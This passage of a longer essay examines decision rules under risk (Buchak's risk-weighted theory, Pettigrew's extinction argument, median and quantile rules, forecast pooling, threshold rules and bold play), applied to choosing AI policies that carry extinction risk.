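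A government that foresees its change of mind has a reason to commit in advance. It would even prefer a guaranteed 49.6 to keeping the choice open. It would also rather commit now than wait to find out, for free, whether researchers will make the offer. Critics of the theory find it odd that a rational agent should give up value to lose options or avoid free information.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, note that Buchak defends avoiding information on the grounds that even free information may be misleading. In this example, if the government learned of the offer, it would take a gamble with a one-in-eleven chance of extinction. Buchak has also argued that people who follow her theory are not vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, though Joyce disputes this.

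These replies make the behaviour easier to understand but don't remove the conflict. The government could stick to its original plan, but it would then have to reject an option that scores far higher under its own rule when it has to choose. Decisions about AI will probably come one after another, so this is a real disadvantage of the theory.

### When extinction is not the worst outcome

In the four example policies, extinction is the worst outcome, so giving extra weight to the worst outcome favours survival. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) shows in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that the extra weight can instead favour extinction if a long future might be miserable. He challenges longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are ensuring that humanity has a long future and making that future good. Longtermists usually defend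 this view by comparing averages.

Pettigrew considers four futures and measures the value of each in years of extremely happy human life. In the best one, ten billion people live such lives at any time for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁹ units. In the worst, the same number suffer for just as long, perhaps because a small ruling group has enslaved them. The table gives his values and probabilities, and the weights that follow if r(p) = p^1.5.

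| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so the mean is strongly positive. But the risk function reduces the weight of the unlikely best outcome and raises the weight of the worst. Because the two futures have equal and opposite values, the miserable one then lowers the score almost five times as much as the happy one raises it.

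A donor can support one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount through peaceful means. The probabilities of the other futures rise or fall in proportion. Supporting the Fund adds about a billion units to the mean, while saving 100 young children from a fatal illness adds about 7,000 years of life. But with an exponent of 1.5, the Foundation scores highest, followed by doing nothing and then the Fund.

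Reversing the ranking doesn't require extreme caution. With Pettigrew's numbers, it reverses at an exponent of about 1.41. A person with a slightly higher exponent, 1.5, would consider a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species of bird about as good as seeing 35 for certain. The squared function we applied to the four policies is more cautious than that.

Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any starting probability of extinction, and even if the donation has a much larger or smaller effect. It can fail if art and knowledge make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. With an exponent of 1.5, it still holds if they raise the value of the happy future by a factor of up to about 2.5. It can also fail if the charities spend part of their money on improving whatever future humanity has.

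The ranking also depends on the probability of the miserable future. At an exponent of 1.5, the Fund comes out ahead if that probability is below about 1 in 24 million instead of 1 in 10 million. Nobody can estimate such a small probability to within a factor of two or three, so the ranking can't guide an actual donation.

Pettigrew offers the result as a challenge to longtermists, who need to explain why morality requires them to maximise an average when other attitudes to risk seem reasonable. He doesn't recommend hastening extinction. He says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, and hopes the paper won't change where anyone gives their money. Many readers will take the result as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, such as the theory of risk or the practice of judging a future by its total happiness.

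### What this means for spread

The argument implies that caution favors extinction, though caution is usually thought to favor survival. If some possible futures are worse than extinction, then certain extinction is a middling outcome with no variance, while survival is a gamble that could turn out much better or much worse.

Suppose extinction has value 0 and survival leads to a future of value 100 or −100. Survival has the higher mean if the good future is more than 50% likely. With r(p) = p², survival has the higher risk-weighted score only if the good future is more than about 71% likely. At 60%, the mean of survival is 20, but its risk-weighted score is −100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28, which is worse than certain extinction.

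The same thing can happen in the earlier version of Fast that has a 5% chance of a future worse than extinction. If that future has value −1,000, the mean is still slightly positive, but the risk-weighted score is −67, so a cautious person would rank Fast below certain extinction. If the bad future has value −100, the score is 20.5 and Fast still ranks above extinction.

Like someone who follows Buchak's theory, an expected utility maximiser with a sufficiently concave utility function would give up a positive mean to avoid a terrible future. Whether a cautious planner should put survival first depends on how likely such futures are and how bad they would be.

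### Choosing risks for other people

So far the argument applies only to donors who are averse to risk. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with an example. Eight hikers are roped together on a dangerous slope. The leader must decide whether to continue up and cannot ask the others. They all agree about how good the summit would be, how bad an injury would be and how likely each is. Five would accept the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that people who choose for a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members.

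Buchak proposed that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strict, because it would forbid a gamble even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the person would refuse it. He would combine everyone's risk functions into a weighted average that gives more weight to cautious ones, and use that average only when the choice could cause harm. Since most people seem to be risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, he thinks even a donor who is comfortable with risk may have to use a cautious risk function when the choice affects the whole future.

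Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that we need to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If an attitude to risk is only a personal judgement about how to pursue one's goals, and doesn't show what is good for the person, it is unclear why a stranger should follow it. A legal guardian or an elected representative might have to, but most donors are neither. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh instead explain the hikers' case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. That duty also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how the patient feels about risk in general. Their explanation seems better to me because it doesn't require treating cautious attitudes as more important than bold ones.

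Future people create a further problem, because what we do now affects who will exist and what they will be like. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone who can have a child now or in ten years. A child born now would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. The parent's choice will be wrong by the standards of whichever child is born, because the cautious child's standards favour waiting for the safe option and the risk-loving child's favour taking the gamble.

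One possible solution is to judge each option by the attitudes to risk of the people who would exist if we chose it. But this could favour raising a child in a slightly worse place, only because people who grow up there learn to like risk and so rate their uncertain prospects more highly. By the same reasoning, an AI policy would count as better if it produced a population that doesn't mind danger.

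### Why respect for others may give no answer

Mogensen argues that the problem is more fundamental, because there are two ways to combine people's attitudes to risk. We could add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then apply a shared risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does. Or we could work out how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own attitude to risk, and then add up the results.

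The Allais gambles show how these methods differ. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude to risk, and both prefer Sure to Slight Risk and Larger Prize to Likelier Prize. Under the first policy, Afryea gets Sure and Beom-seok gets Larger Prize. Under the second, Afryea gets Slight Risk and Beom-seok gets Likelier Prize. Both prefer the first policy. But whichever ticket comes up, the two policies pay the same amounts and differ at most in who gets which amount, so someone who looks only at total welfare has no reason to prefer either.

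Mogensen concludes that respecting people's attitudes to risk requires working out each person's prospects first, since a policy that both people dislike would be hard to justify to either of them. Pettigrew replies that donors need to justify only their choice of risk function, and that a moral theory can then supply the values. Mogensen answers that this would do little to satisfy two people who can see that another policy was better for both.

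For the long-run future, working out each person's prospects first is usually impossible. This requires a welfare level for every person in every outcome, and someone who never exists has no welfare level. If a policy might lead to extinction, almost every future person exists in some of its outcomes and not in others. Counting only people who are certain to exist would leave out nearly everyone in the long-run future. We could give people who never exist a welfare of zero, but Mogensen finds it incredible that they have any welfare level.

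Another method is to work out people's prospects separately for each possible population, then apply the risk function again across the populations. Mogensen gives an example in which this goes wrong. Adding one person with a life worth living to one outcome, without making anyone worse off, lowers the gamble's score from 6.67 to 4.56. With the extra person, two outcomes contain the same people, so the method groups them together and penalises the uncertainty between them twice.

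Mogensen's objection weakens the claim that everyone must choose cautiously for future generations. Pettigrew's original result still applies to a donor who is personally averse to risk and accepts the rest of his assumptions.

### Better ways to avoid a terrible future

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that such a donor shouldn't try to hasten extinction. To avoid a long and miserable future, it may be better to work directly on its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarian rule, war or factory farming. Shifting a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a decent one is better than shifting it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk.

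With Pettigrew's numbers, supporting the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of the miserable future by about one in a trillion and raises the risk-weighted score by about 9 million units at an exponent of 1.5. Moving the same one in a trillion to the mediocre future instead would raise the score more, by about 15 million units, because it wouldn't reduce the chances of the better futures.

Direct work might be harder, so a donor might achieve a smaller reduction with the same money. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think real attempts to bring about extinction would also make a miserable future more likely. The peaceful foundation in Pettigrew's example has no realistic counterpart, because humanity is very unlikely to end through voluntary choices about having children, and violent methods would cause suffering whether or not they succeeded. A dangerous AI might leave people alive but powerless.

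They also describe a case in which caution about risk leads to strange advice about timing. If civilisation survives on two planets, there is a 70% chance that both become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², the gamble on one planet scores −2, so extinction is better for each planet under the theory. People on our planet can either end their civilisation now or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting them prevent civilisation on the other planet too.

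Ending it now scores −2, because the other planet still faces the gamble. Waiting scores −15.5, even though it creates a chance to prevent that gamble. Waiting halves the probability of both utopia and dystopia on the other planet, but the risk function cuts utopia's weight by three quarters and dystopia's by less than half. Waiting here carries no danger of being misled, unlike in the case of free information. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is reason enough to reject the theory.

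### Bad outcomes for the world, or wasted effort?

*Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), an early version of Pettigrew's paper, mentions that Buchak used the same theory in a 2019 lecture to argue that money should go first to averting extinction, then to improving the health of people alive today, and then to raising the chance of a wonderful long-term future. That order makes sense if extinction is close to the worst thing that could happen.

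People who call themselves risk-averse may also mean that they don't want to waste their efforts. This attitude can count against a project that caution about the fate of the world would favor. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival, survival is worth 100 points, and a safety project has a 0.1% chance of preventing extinction and a 0.05% chance of causing it. The project raises the mean by 0.05 points. If we apply r(p) = p² to the fate of the world, the project adds 0.08 points, which is more than it adds to the mean. If we apply the same function to the difference the project makes, it scores −0.1 points, because the small chance of success gets almost no weight and the small chance of doing harm gets about twice its usual weight.

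Cost-effectiveness estimates for charitable causes show a similar split, and even their sign can depend on which kind of caution a donor has in mind. Long-term projects against existential risk score far above malaria prevention for donors with a moderate aversion to bad states of the world, but below zero for donors with a moderate aversion to having no effect or doing harm. Malaria prevention and campaigns for cage-free hens stay positive for this second group. A strong aversion to uncertainty about the probabilities can also push the riskier existential-risk projects below zero, even for donors who care only about the state of the world. The estimates rely on speculative inputs, especially how long the benefits of preventing a catastrophe would last.

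## When is the median a sensible guide, and when does it mislead?

A rule that maximises an average, with or without extra weight on the worst outcomes, depends on every outcome a policy could lead to, while a median rule depends only on the middle one. People also use medians to summarise several estimates of one risk when experts or models disagree. Both uses of the median work well in many everyday cases, but both can hide a large chance of extinction.

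### Choosing by the middle outcome

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued for ranking policies by their medians in *Median utility rather than mean?* (2015). One advantage is that the rule needs only an ordering of the possible futures. Rostek's *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010) gives careers and school grades as examples of outcomes people can rank but not measure. If an analyst assigns numbers to such outcomes and averages them, the recommendation may depend on the choice of numbers rather than on anyone's preferences.

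The median is also unaffected by tiny chances of enormous payoffs, and it exists for gambles that have no finite mean. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins 2 points if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 point to the mean, so the mean is infinite. But half the games end on the first toss, so the median prize is 2, which is much closer to what most people would pay to play.

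A median rule would still be hard to accept if it gave strange advice about ordinary choices. Armstrong answers that the median and the mean never differ by more than one standard deviation. When someone combines many independent choices of similar size, the standard deviation shrinks relative to the mean, so the two rules give nearly the same advice.

Samuelson's colleague refused a coin toss to win $200 or lose $100, but would have accepted 100 such tosses. Choosing by the median can lead to the same decisions. One toss has a median of −$100, if we take the lower of the two middle outcomes. A hundred tosses have a median gain of $5,000, which is also their mean.

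This works only if the person decides about all the tosses together. *Against Expected Utility*, an online essay that also defends median rules, accepts that someone who applied the rule separately to each choice could make inconsistent decisions. It recommends choosing one policy for a whole lifetime. Armstrong thinks making a single choice also weakens the main objection from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A median rule satisfies Completeness and Transitivity but violates Continuity and Independence. The usual practical reason for respecting Independence is that a series of trades could exploit anyone who doesn't, but a person who makes only one choice never faces a series. Some readers replied that the axioms were always about single choices, so Armstrong's argument doesn't remove the reason for accepting them.

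A median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, but this limit provides little reassurance for the four example policies. The Fast policy has a standard deviation of 49.7, and its median is 45 points above its mean.

### Other points in the distribution

The median is the 50% quantile. The 25% quantile, for example, is the smallest value for which there is at least a 25% chance that the outcome is at or below it. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied decision-makers who pick a level and then choose the option with the highest quantile at that level. Rostek later identified five conditions on a person's preferences that, together, are equivalent to choosing this way.

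The level reflects how cautious the decision-maker is. At the lowest level, they judge each option by its worst possible outcome, and at the highest level by its best. The choice among the four policies changes completely between these extremes.

| Level | Halt | Tested | Fast | Rushed | Highest quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tie |
| 15% | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Halt |
| 25% | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 | Tested |
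| 50% | 40 | 50 | 100 | 0 | Fast |
| 60% | 40 | 50 | 100 | 100 | Fast and Rushed |
| 75% | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | All except Halt |

A median rule is close to an extreme case of Buchak's theory. If her risk function turned every probability up to 50% into 0 and every higher probability into 1, each policy's score would be its median. Her theory excludes this function because it requires a risk function to give higher probabilities higher values.

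One theoretical argument for quantile rules is a proof by Chambers, reported by Rostek, that they are essentially the only rules that meet two conditions. The rule must use only the ranking of outcomes, and it must never rank one policy below another if the first is at least as likely to reach every level of value. Anyone who refuses to put numbers on how good futures are therefore has few alternatives.

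The drawback is that it makes no difference how far the other outcomes are above or below the chosen quantile. Fast would still have a median of 100 if a future of value 99 replaced extinction. Rostek warns against using quantile rules when the spread of outcomes is a concern, as it surely is when one outcome is extinction.

### Risks below 50%

A comment on Armstrong's essay describes a policy that could lead to one pony, two ponies or the conversion of the universe into paperclips. If the three are equally likely, the median outcome is one pony. A policy that guarantees one pony has the same median, so a median rule ranks the two policies equally, even though the first has a one-third chance of ending the world.

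When a policy can end only in extinction or in a future of value 100, the median works like a switch at 50%.

| Extinction risk | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 100 |
| 45% | 55 | 100 |
| 55% | 45 | 0 |
| 95% | 5 | 0 |

Someone who ranks policies by their medians would see no benefit in cutting the risk from 95% to 55%, or from 45% to 5%, although each cut saves the world in 40 cases out of 100. But a cut from 51% to 49% would raise the median from 0 to 100. This is why ranking by medians separates Fast and Rushed so sharply.

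Manski recognised a general version of this weakness. A quantile rule never prefers an option that is worse than another at some quantiles and better at none, but it may treat the two options as equal. He suggested using other quantiles to break ties. If a planner compares medians first and then the 25% quantiles, a policy with a 5% risk of extinction beats one with a 45% risk. This helps only when the medians are exactly equal. If avoiding extinction leads to a future of value 99 under the safer policy and 100 under the riskier one, the safer policy has the lower median, and the planner accepts 40 extra percentage points of extinction risk to raise the median by one point.

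The policy with the highest median doesn't always do best in most possible worlds, although *Against Expected Utility* defends the median on those grounds. Suppose one policy has a 49% chance of extinction and a 51% chance of value 51, while another has a 51% chance of value 50 and a 49% chance of value 100. The first policy's median is one point higher, but if the results are independent, the second does better 74% of the time and carries no risk of extinction.

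The rule also gives no reason to prepare for a disaster. As a critic of Armstrong's essay points out, losing a house is bad enough to put the owner in the worse half of possible outcomes, with or without an insurance payment. The payment therefore has no effect on the median, and under the rule house insurance isn't worth buying at any price. The same would be true of food stores or shelters for a catastrophe with a 30% chance of happening.

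Armstrong tests his proposal on seatbelts. Suppose each car trip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal accident that a seatbelt would prevent, and a person makes 30,000 trips. Someone who never wore a seatbelt would have a 26% chance of dying this way. The median life includes no such accident, so the rule recommends not wearing a seatbelt, to avoid the small inconvenience.

Armstrong calls this result ridiculous, but blames it on looking at seatbelts in isolation. People also cross roads, stand near the edges of tall buildings and make many other choices that carry small risks. If a lifetime contains 200,000 choices as dangerous as these car trips, taking no precautions would give an 86% chance of death. The rule then recommends precautions in about 131,000 of them, which leaves just under a 50% chance of death.

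To lower the risk of death the rule allows, Armstrong adds injuries to the example. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so someone who keeps their lifetime chance of any injury below 50% will usually have a far lower chance of dying. His critic replies that the rule still does not distinguish a 49% chance of a light injury from a 49% chance of death. The critic also imagines a button that has a 49% chance of killing whoever presses it and otherwise pays them $5. Armstrong accepts that a median rule leads to bad decisions in isolated cases like this, but expects it to do much better across the many choices of a real life.

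A choice that risks extinction is closer to the button than to the seatbelt, because its outcome outweighs all the smaller decisions around it, and extinction would end those decisions. The median isn't a much better guide to a series of such choices. Suppose a government can adopt a series of AI systems, each with some benefit and a 10% risk of extinction. The chance of surviving six of them is 53%, and for seven it is 48%. A planner who compares whole plans by their medians would accept six however small the benefit, but refuse a seventh however large its benefit. If humanity survived the six and the planner started again, they would accept six more, although the chance of surviving all 12 was only 28% at the outset.

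The median is more useful as a description of what will probably happen. An electrical engineer who commented on Armstrong's essay starts each design by assuming that every part has its rated value. If the 220-ohm resistors may be off by 10%, the engineer then checks whether the circuit still works at 198 and 242 ohms. A government could similarly use a policy's median to describe the likely result, then consider the chance of extinction separately.

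### Averaging several quantiles

In *mean of quantiles*, Armstrong proposed a compromise between the median and the mean. The simplest version averages the quantiles at 25%, 50% and 75%. Adding more quantiles at equal intervals brings the result closer to the mean, if the mean exists.

| Policy | 3 quantiles | 9 quantiles | 99 quantiles | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 40 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 38 |
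| Tested | 66.7 | 50 | 54.5 | 55 |
| Fast | 66.7 | 55.6 | 54.5 | 55 |
| Rushed | 33.3 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 45 |

With three quantiles, Tested and Fast tie and Halt beats Rushed. With nine quantiles, Fast scores well above Tested, but only because two of them fall exactly on the boundaries between Tested's outcomes. With 99, every score is within one point of the mean.

The number of quantiles also determines how improbable a catastrophe must be to have no effect on the choice. With three quantiles, the probability must be below 25%, and with 99 it must be below 1%. Using more quantiles takes account of less probable catastrophes, but also of the improbable, enormous rewards that the median was attractive for ignoring. Armstrong notes that, with enough quantiles, someone following the rule will pay Pascal's mugger, a stranger who asks for a small sum and promises an astronomically large reward.

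A reader suggested using the trimmed mean instead, a standard statistic that discards a fixed share of the distribution at each end and averages the rest. Trimming 10% from each end of Halt would remove its entire risk of extinction and leave a guaranteed value of 40. Statisticians often trim data because extreme measurements may be mistakes, but that reason doesn't apply to a 10% chance of extinction.

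Another reader asked what the compromise is supposed to optimise. The best answer in the discussion was that people should pick whichever rule matches what they want, but that gives a government no way to choose between using three quantiles and using 99.

### When estimates of a risk disagree

Suppose three models of the same AI policy give extinction risks of 1%, 2% and 60%, and we think each model is equally likely to be right. The median is 2%, the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 4.9%, and the ordinary average is 21%.

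For a single decision, the chance of extinction is 21%. If 300 planets adopted the policy and each model were correct on 100 of them, we would expect extinction on one planet where the 1% model was correct, two where the 2% model was correct and 60 where the 60% model was correct. That makes 63 planets out of 300, or 21%. We don't know which kind of planet we are on, so our own chance is the same.

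Using the median risk instead of the mean can lead to a bad decision. Suppose survival is worth 100 points, and a safety measure would remove the whole risk but subtract 10 points. At the mean risk of 21%, the measure raises the mean score from 79 to 90. A planner who used the median risk of 2% would reject the measure, thinking it lowered the mean score from 98 to 90.

The average is also the best single forecast under the usual scoring methods. One of these, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the three models are equally credible, a forecast of 21% has an expected score of 0.166, compared with 0.202 for a forecast of 2%.

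All this assumes that the three models are equally credible. If the 60% model has only a 5% chance of being right and the other two share the rest equally, the average falls to 4.4%. People who distrust a high estimate should therefore argue for giving it less weight. Using the median instead means almost ignoring how high the estimate is, without having to justify doing so.

### "Dissolving" the risk from AI

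*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay written for a charitable fund's contest, estimates how likely an out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to cause an existential catastrophe if someone builds AGI, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The essay borrows a model from Carlsmith in which six things must all be true for the catastrophe to happen, and uses a geometric mean to reach an unusually low estimate.

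The essay's survey covered 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The table shows their average probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
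| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives a risk of 18.7%. The author then ran 5,000 simulations to show how uncertain this figure was. Each simulation picked one person's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, which became the headline estimate.

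A smaller example shows where the low number comes from. Suppose there are only two steps, and for each step half of the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. If we pick one answer at random for each step and multiply them, the four equally likely results are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The result is high only when both answers are high. The median and the geometric mean are both 9%, but the ordinary average is 25%, which is also the product of the average answers for the two steps, 50% and 50%.

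The same is true of the essay's model. Because the simulations pick each answer independently, their mean should be close to 18.7%. The essay puts it lower, at perhaps around 15%. Either figure is roughly ten times the headline estimate, which is therefore low mostly because of how the author summarised the results, not because of anything new about AI.

The essay adapts its method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no signs of alien civilisations. It explains their idea with a coin toss that decides whether the universe contains ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of seeing nobody. The average misleads here because it is an expected number of civilisations, not the chance that there are any. In the AI model, each simulation already produces a probability of catastrophe, and the average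 of equally likely probabilities is the overall probability, so the comparison with aliens is a poor reason to replace the average with the median.

The essay also acknowledges that its method is very sensitive to correlation between the steps. In the two-step example, if anyone who is right to worry about one step is also right to worry about the other, the only possible results are 1% and 81%, and the average rises from 25% to 41%. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, higher than the 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Such correlation could explain the difference, but so could inconsistency in their answers.

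The author cares less about the 1.6% than about the spread of the results, and recommends finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. This advice is sound even if the headline claim is wrong. In the example with three models, learning which one was right would raise the mean from 90 to about 95.7, because the planner would then adopt the safety measure only if it was the 60% model.

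### Combining the judgements of experts

An ordinary average isn't always the best way to combine forecasts from different people, partly because it hardly responds to very confident low estimates. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%. If the second expert instead says 0.001%, which is a thousand times lower, the average falls only to about 5%.

A geometric mean responds much more, but applying it directly to probabilities can give results that don't add up to 100%. For the three models, it gives 4.9% for extinction and 72.9% for survival. Forecasters therefore usually apply it to the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. This gives 6.3% for extinction and 93.7% for survival.

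Averaging odds this way also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose two experts put a risk at 1% and 50%, and then both learn something that doubles the odds. The geometric mean of the odds gives 16.7% whether we combine their estimates before or after this update. The ordinary average of the probabilities gives 40.6% if we combine first and 34.3% if we update first. To remove the difference, we would also have to reweight the experts by how well each had predicted the new evidence.

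Defenders of geometric pooling argue that it often forecasts better when several experts judge the same question from similar evidence. An extreme answer may then be partly a mistake, and the method limits how far one high estimate can raise the result. If three experts have studied the same evidence and one has misjudged it, 6.3% may be a better forecast than 21%. But if the three numbers are the chances of extinction in three possible worlds, the overall chance is 21%. A planner might need both methods, first using geometric pooling to combine the experts' judgements about each possible world and then taking an ordinary average across the worlds.

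### Can governments use survey estimates?

In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. If we thought each respondent was equally likely to be right, we would use the mean. However, these answers are almost two years old, and the low response rate makes it hard to know whom they represent.

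Other groups give much lower figures. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another about existential risks. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars, put it at 0.38%.

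These differences can matter more than the choice between a median and a mean. With a gamma of 2, Jones's planner would accept a risk of up to 4.9% for fast growth alone. The December 2024 median and mean are both above this limit, while both tournament medians are below it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with observations of thousands of small impacts. There are no comparable records or theories for extinction caused by AI, so a forecast is only a judgement.

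A good track record doesn't solve this problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never reports less than 1%. The second would badly exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk. But with the Brier score, it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that the first forecaster would score better. With another common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million.

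Combining many forecasts won't remove a bias they share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect forecasts of extinction risk do share one, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to join the communities that make them. They also think a government must be able to justify its estimates to the people whose freedom it restricts. They recommend policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions could increase the risk.

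A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and governments should also want policies that work well if the risk is high. This seems right, because a decision to let development continue also relies on a judgement about the risk, even if nobody states it as a number. That decision also exposes people to a danger they may not have accepted.

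A decision-maker can rely less on a precise estimate by calculating how high the risk would have to be to change the decision. For someone who maximises the mean, the safety measure that gives up 10 points to remove the whole risk is worth adopting if the risk is above 10%, so they don't need to know whether it is 20% or 60%. The survey figures run from 0.38% to 18.3%, on both sides of 10%, so they aren't enough to decide whether to adopt this measure. They would be enough to justify a measure that gave up a tenth of a point to remove the risk, because they are all above 0.1%.

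## When does aiming for a minimum outcome make a gamble worthwhile?

A government that can't estimate the value of every future may still be able to say which futures would be good enough. It could then use a threshold rule, choosing the policy most likely to reach a stated minimum value. Under this rule, a wide spread of possible outcomes can be an advantage. An American football team that is 30 points behind with eight minutes left will lose if it keeps making short, safe passes. It should try long passes, even though they usually fail, because losing by 40 points is no worse than losing by 30. The team in the lead should avoid such risks.

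### Above and below the minimum

Suppose a policy's outcomes follow a bell curve and success means an outcome of at least 70. The chance of success depends on how many standard deviations separate the mean from 70. With a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, the gap is three standard deviations, and the chance of success is 0.1%. If the standard deviation rises to 30, the gap is one standard deviation and the chance is 16%. With a mean of 80, the same increase makes success less likely.

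| Mean | Chance of reaching 70, standard deviation 10 | Chance of reaching 70, standard deviation 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 70 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 84% | 63% |

More spread always moves the chance of reaching the minimum towards 50%, because a very wide bell curve has almost half its probability on each side of any fixed value. If the average outcome is below the minimum, a planner can therefore improve the chance of success by adding spread, but can never make success more likely than failure this way.

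Such a planner would accept a much lower mean to get more spread. A policy with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 50 also has a 16% chance of reaching 70, so the planner would prefer it to the original policy, which has twice the mean. The extra spread also makes very bad outcomes more likely. With a mean of 40, raising the standard deviation from 10 to 30 raises the chance of a result below zero from 0.003% to 9%. This has no effect on the planner's choice because every result below 70 counts as an equal failure under the threshold rule.

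### How the minimum changes the ranking

The table shows the chance that each of the four example policies reaches various minimum values.

| Minimum | Halt | Tested | Fast | Rushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 80% | 55% | 45% |
| 50 | 10% | 80% | 55% | 45% |
| 70 | 0% | 30% | 55% | 45% |

At a minimum of 40, the order from best to worst is Halt, Tested, Fast, Rushed. Raising the minimum to 70 changes the order to Fast, Rushed, Tested, Halt, even though the probabilities and values stay the same. Rushed, with its 55% risk of extinction, now beats Tested because Tested's most likely future no longer meets the minimum.

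Fast is a mean-preserving spread of Tested, so every risk-averse person prefers Tested. A planner with a minimum of 70 does not, and so is not risk-averse in that sense. The threshold rule maximises expected utility, with a utility of 0 below the minimum and 1 at or above it. It therefore satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which a median rule does not.

However, few people's values jump so suddenly. With a minimum of 70, a planner would give up a guaranteed future of value 69 for a 1% chance of value 70 and a 99% chance of extinction. Choosing by the median creates a similar problem, except that the switch happens at a fixed probability, 50%, instead of a fixed value. A threshold rule is reasonable only when something important changes at the minimum.

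### Bold play

A debt can create a real threshold. Shepp (2009) describes a gambler whom the mafia will kill unless he repays what he owes. He has less than the full amount, and the casino offers only bets that lose money on average. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how such a gambler should play in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*.

Suppose a gambler has 25, owes 100, and can make even-money bets with a 45% chance of winning. Dubins and Savage's answer is bold play: staking everything, or just enough to reach the goal, whichever is less. The gambler stakes 25, and if he wins, he stakes all 50. He needs to win both bets, so his chance of success is 0.45², or about 20%, and making smaller bets would lower it.

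| Stake on each bet | Chance of turning 25 into 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 3.5 million |
| 5 | 3% |
| 25 | 18% |
| Bold play | 20% |

The casino keeps an average of 10% of every stake, so the gambler should reach his goal while staking as little in total as possible. With bold play he stakes an average of 47.5 and loses an average of 4.75. With bets of 1, he plays an average of about 250 times and loses, on average, almost all of his 25.

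*Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* explains that no strategy has a better chance of reaching the goal than bold play when the chance of winning each even-money bet is below one half. Shepp notes that some other strategies do equally well. When the odds favour the gambler, *Timid Play is Optimal When the Trials are Favorable* shows that he should instead make the smallest bet the casino allows. With a 55% chance of winning each bet, bets of 1 turn 25 into 100 more than 99% of the time, while bold play succeeds 30% of the time.

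A similar pattern can appear when two players bet against each other. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* finds an equilibrium in which the disadvantaged player is bold, the other is timid, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Chen et al., in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos in the presence of inflation*, report a proof that bold play remains the best strategy in unfavourable even-money games when inflation keeps raising the goal.

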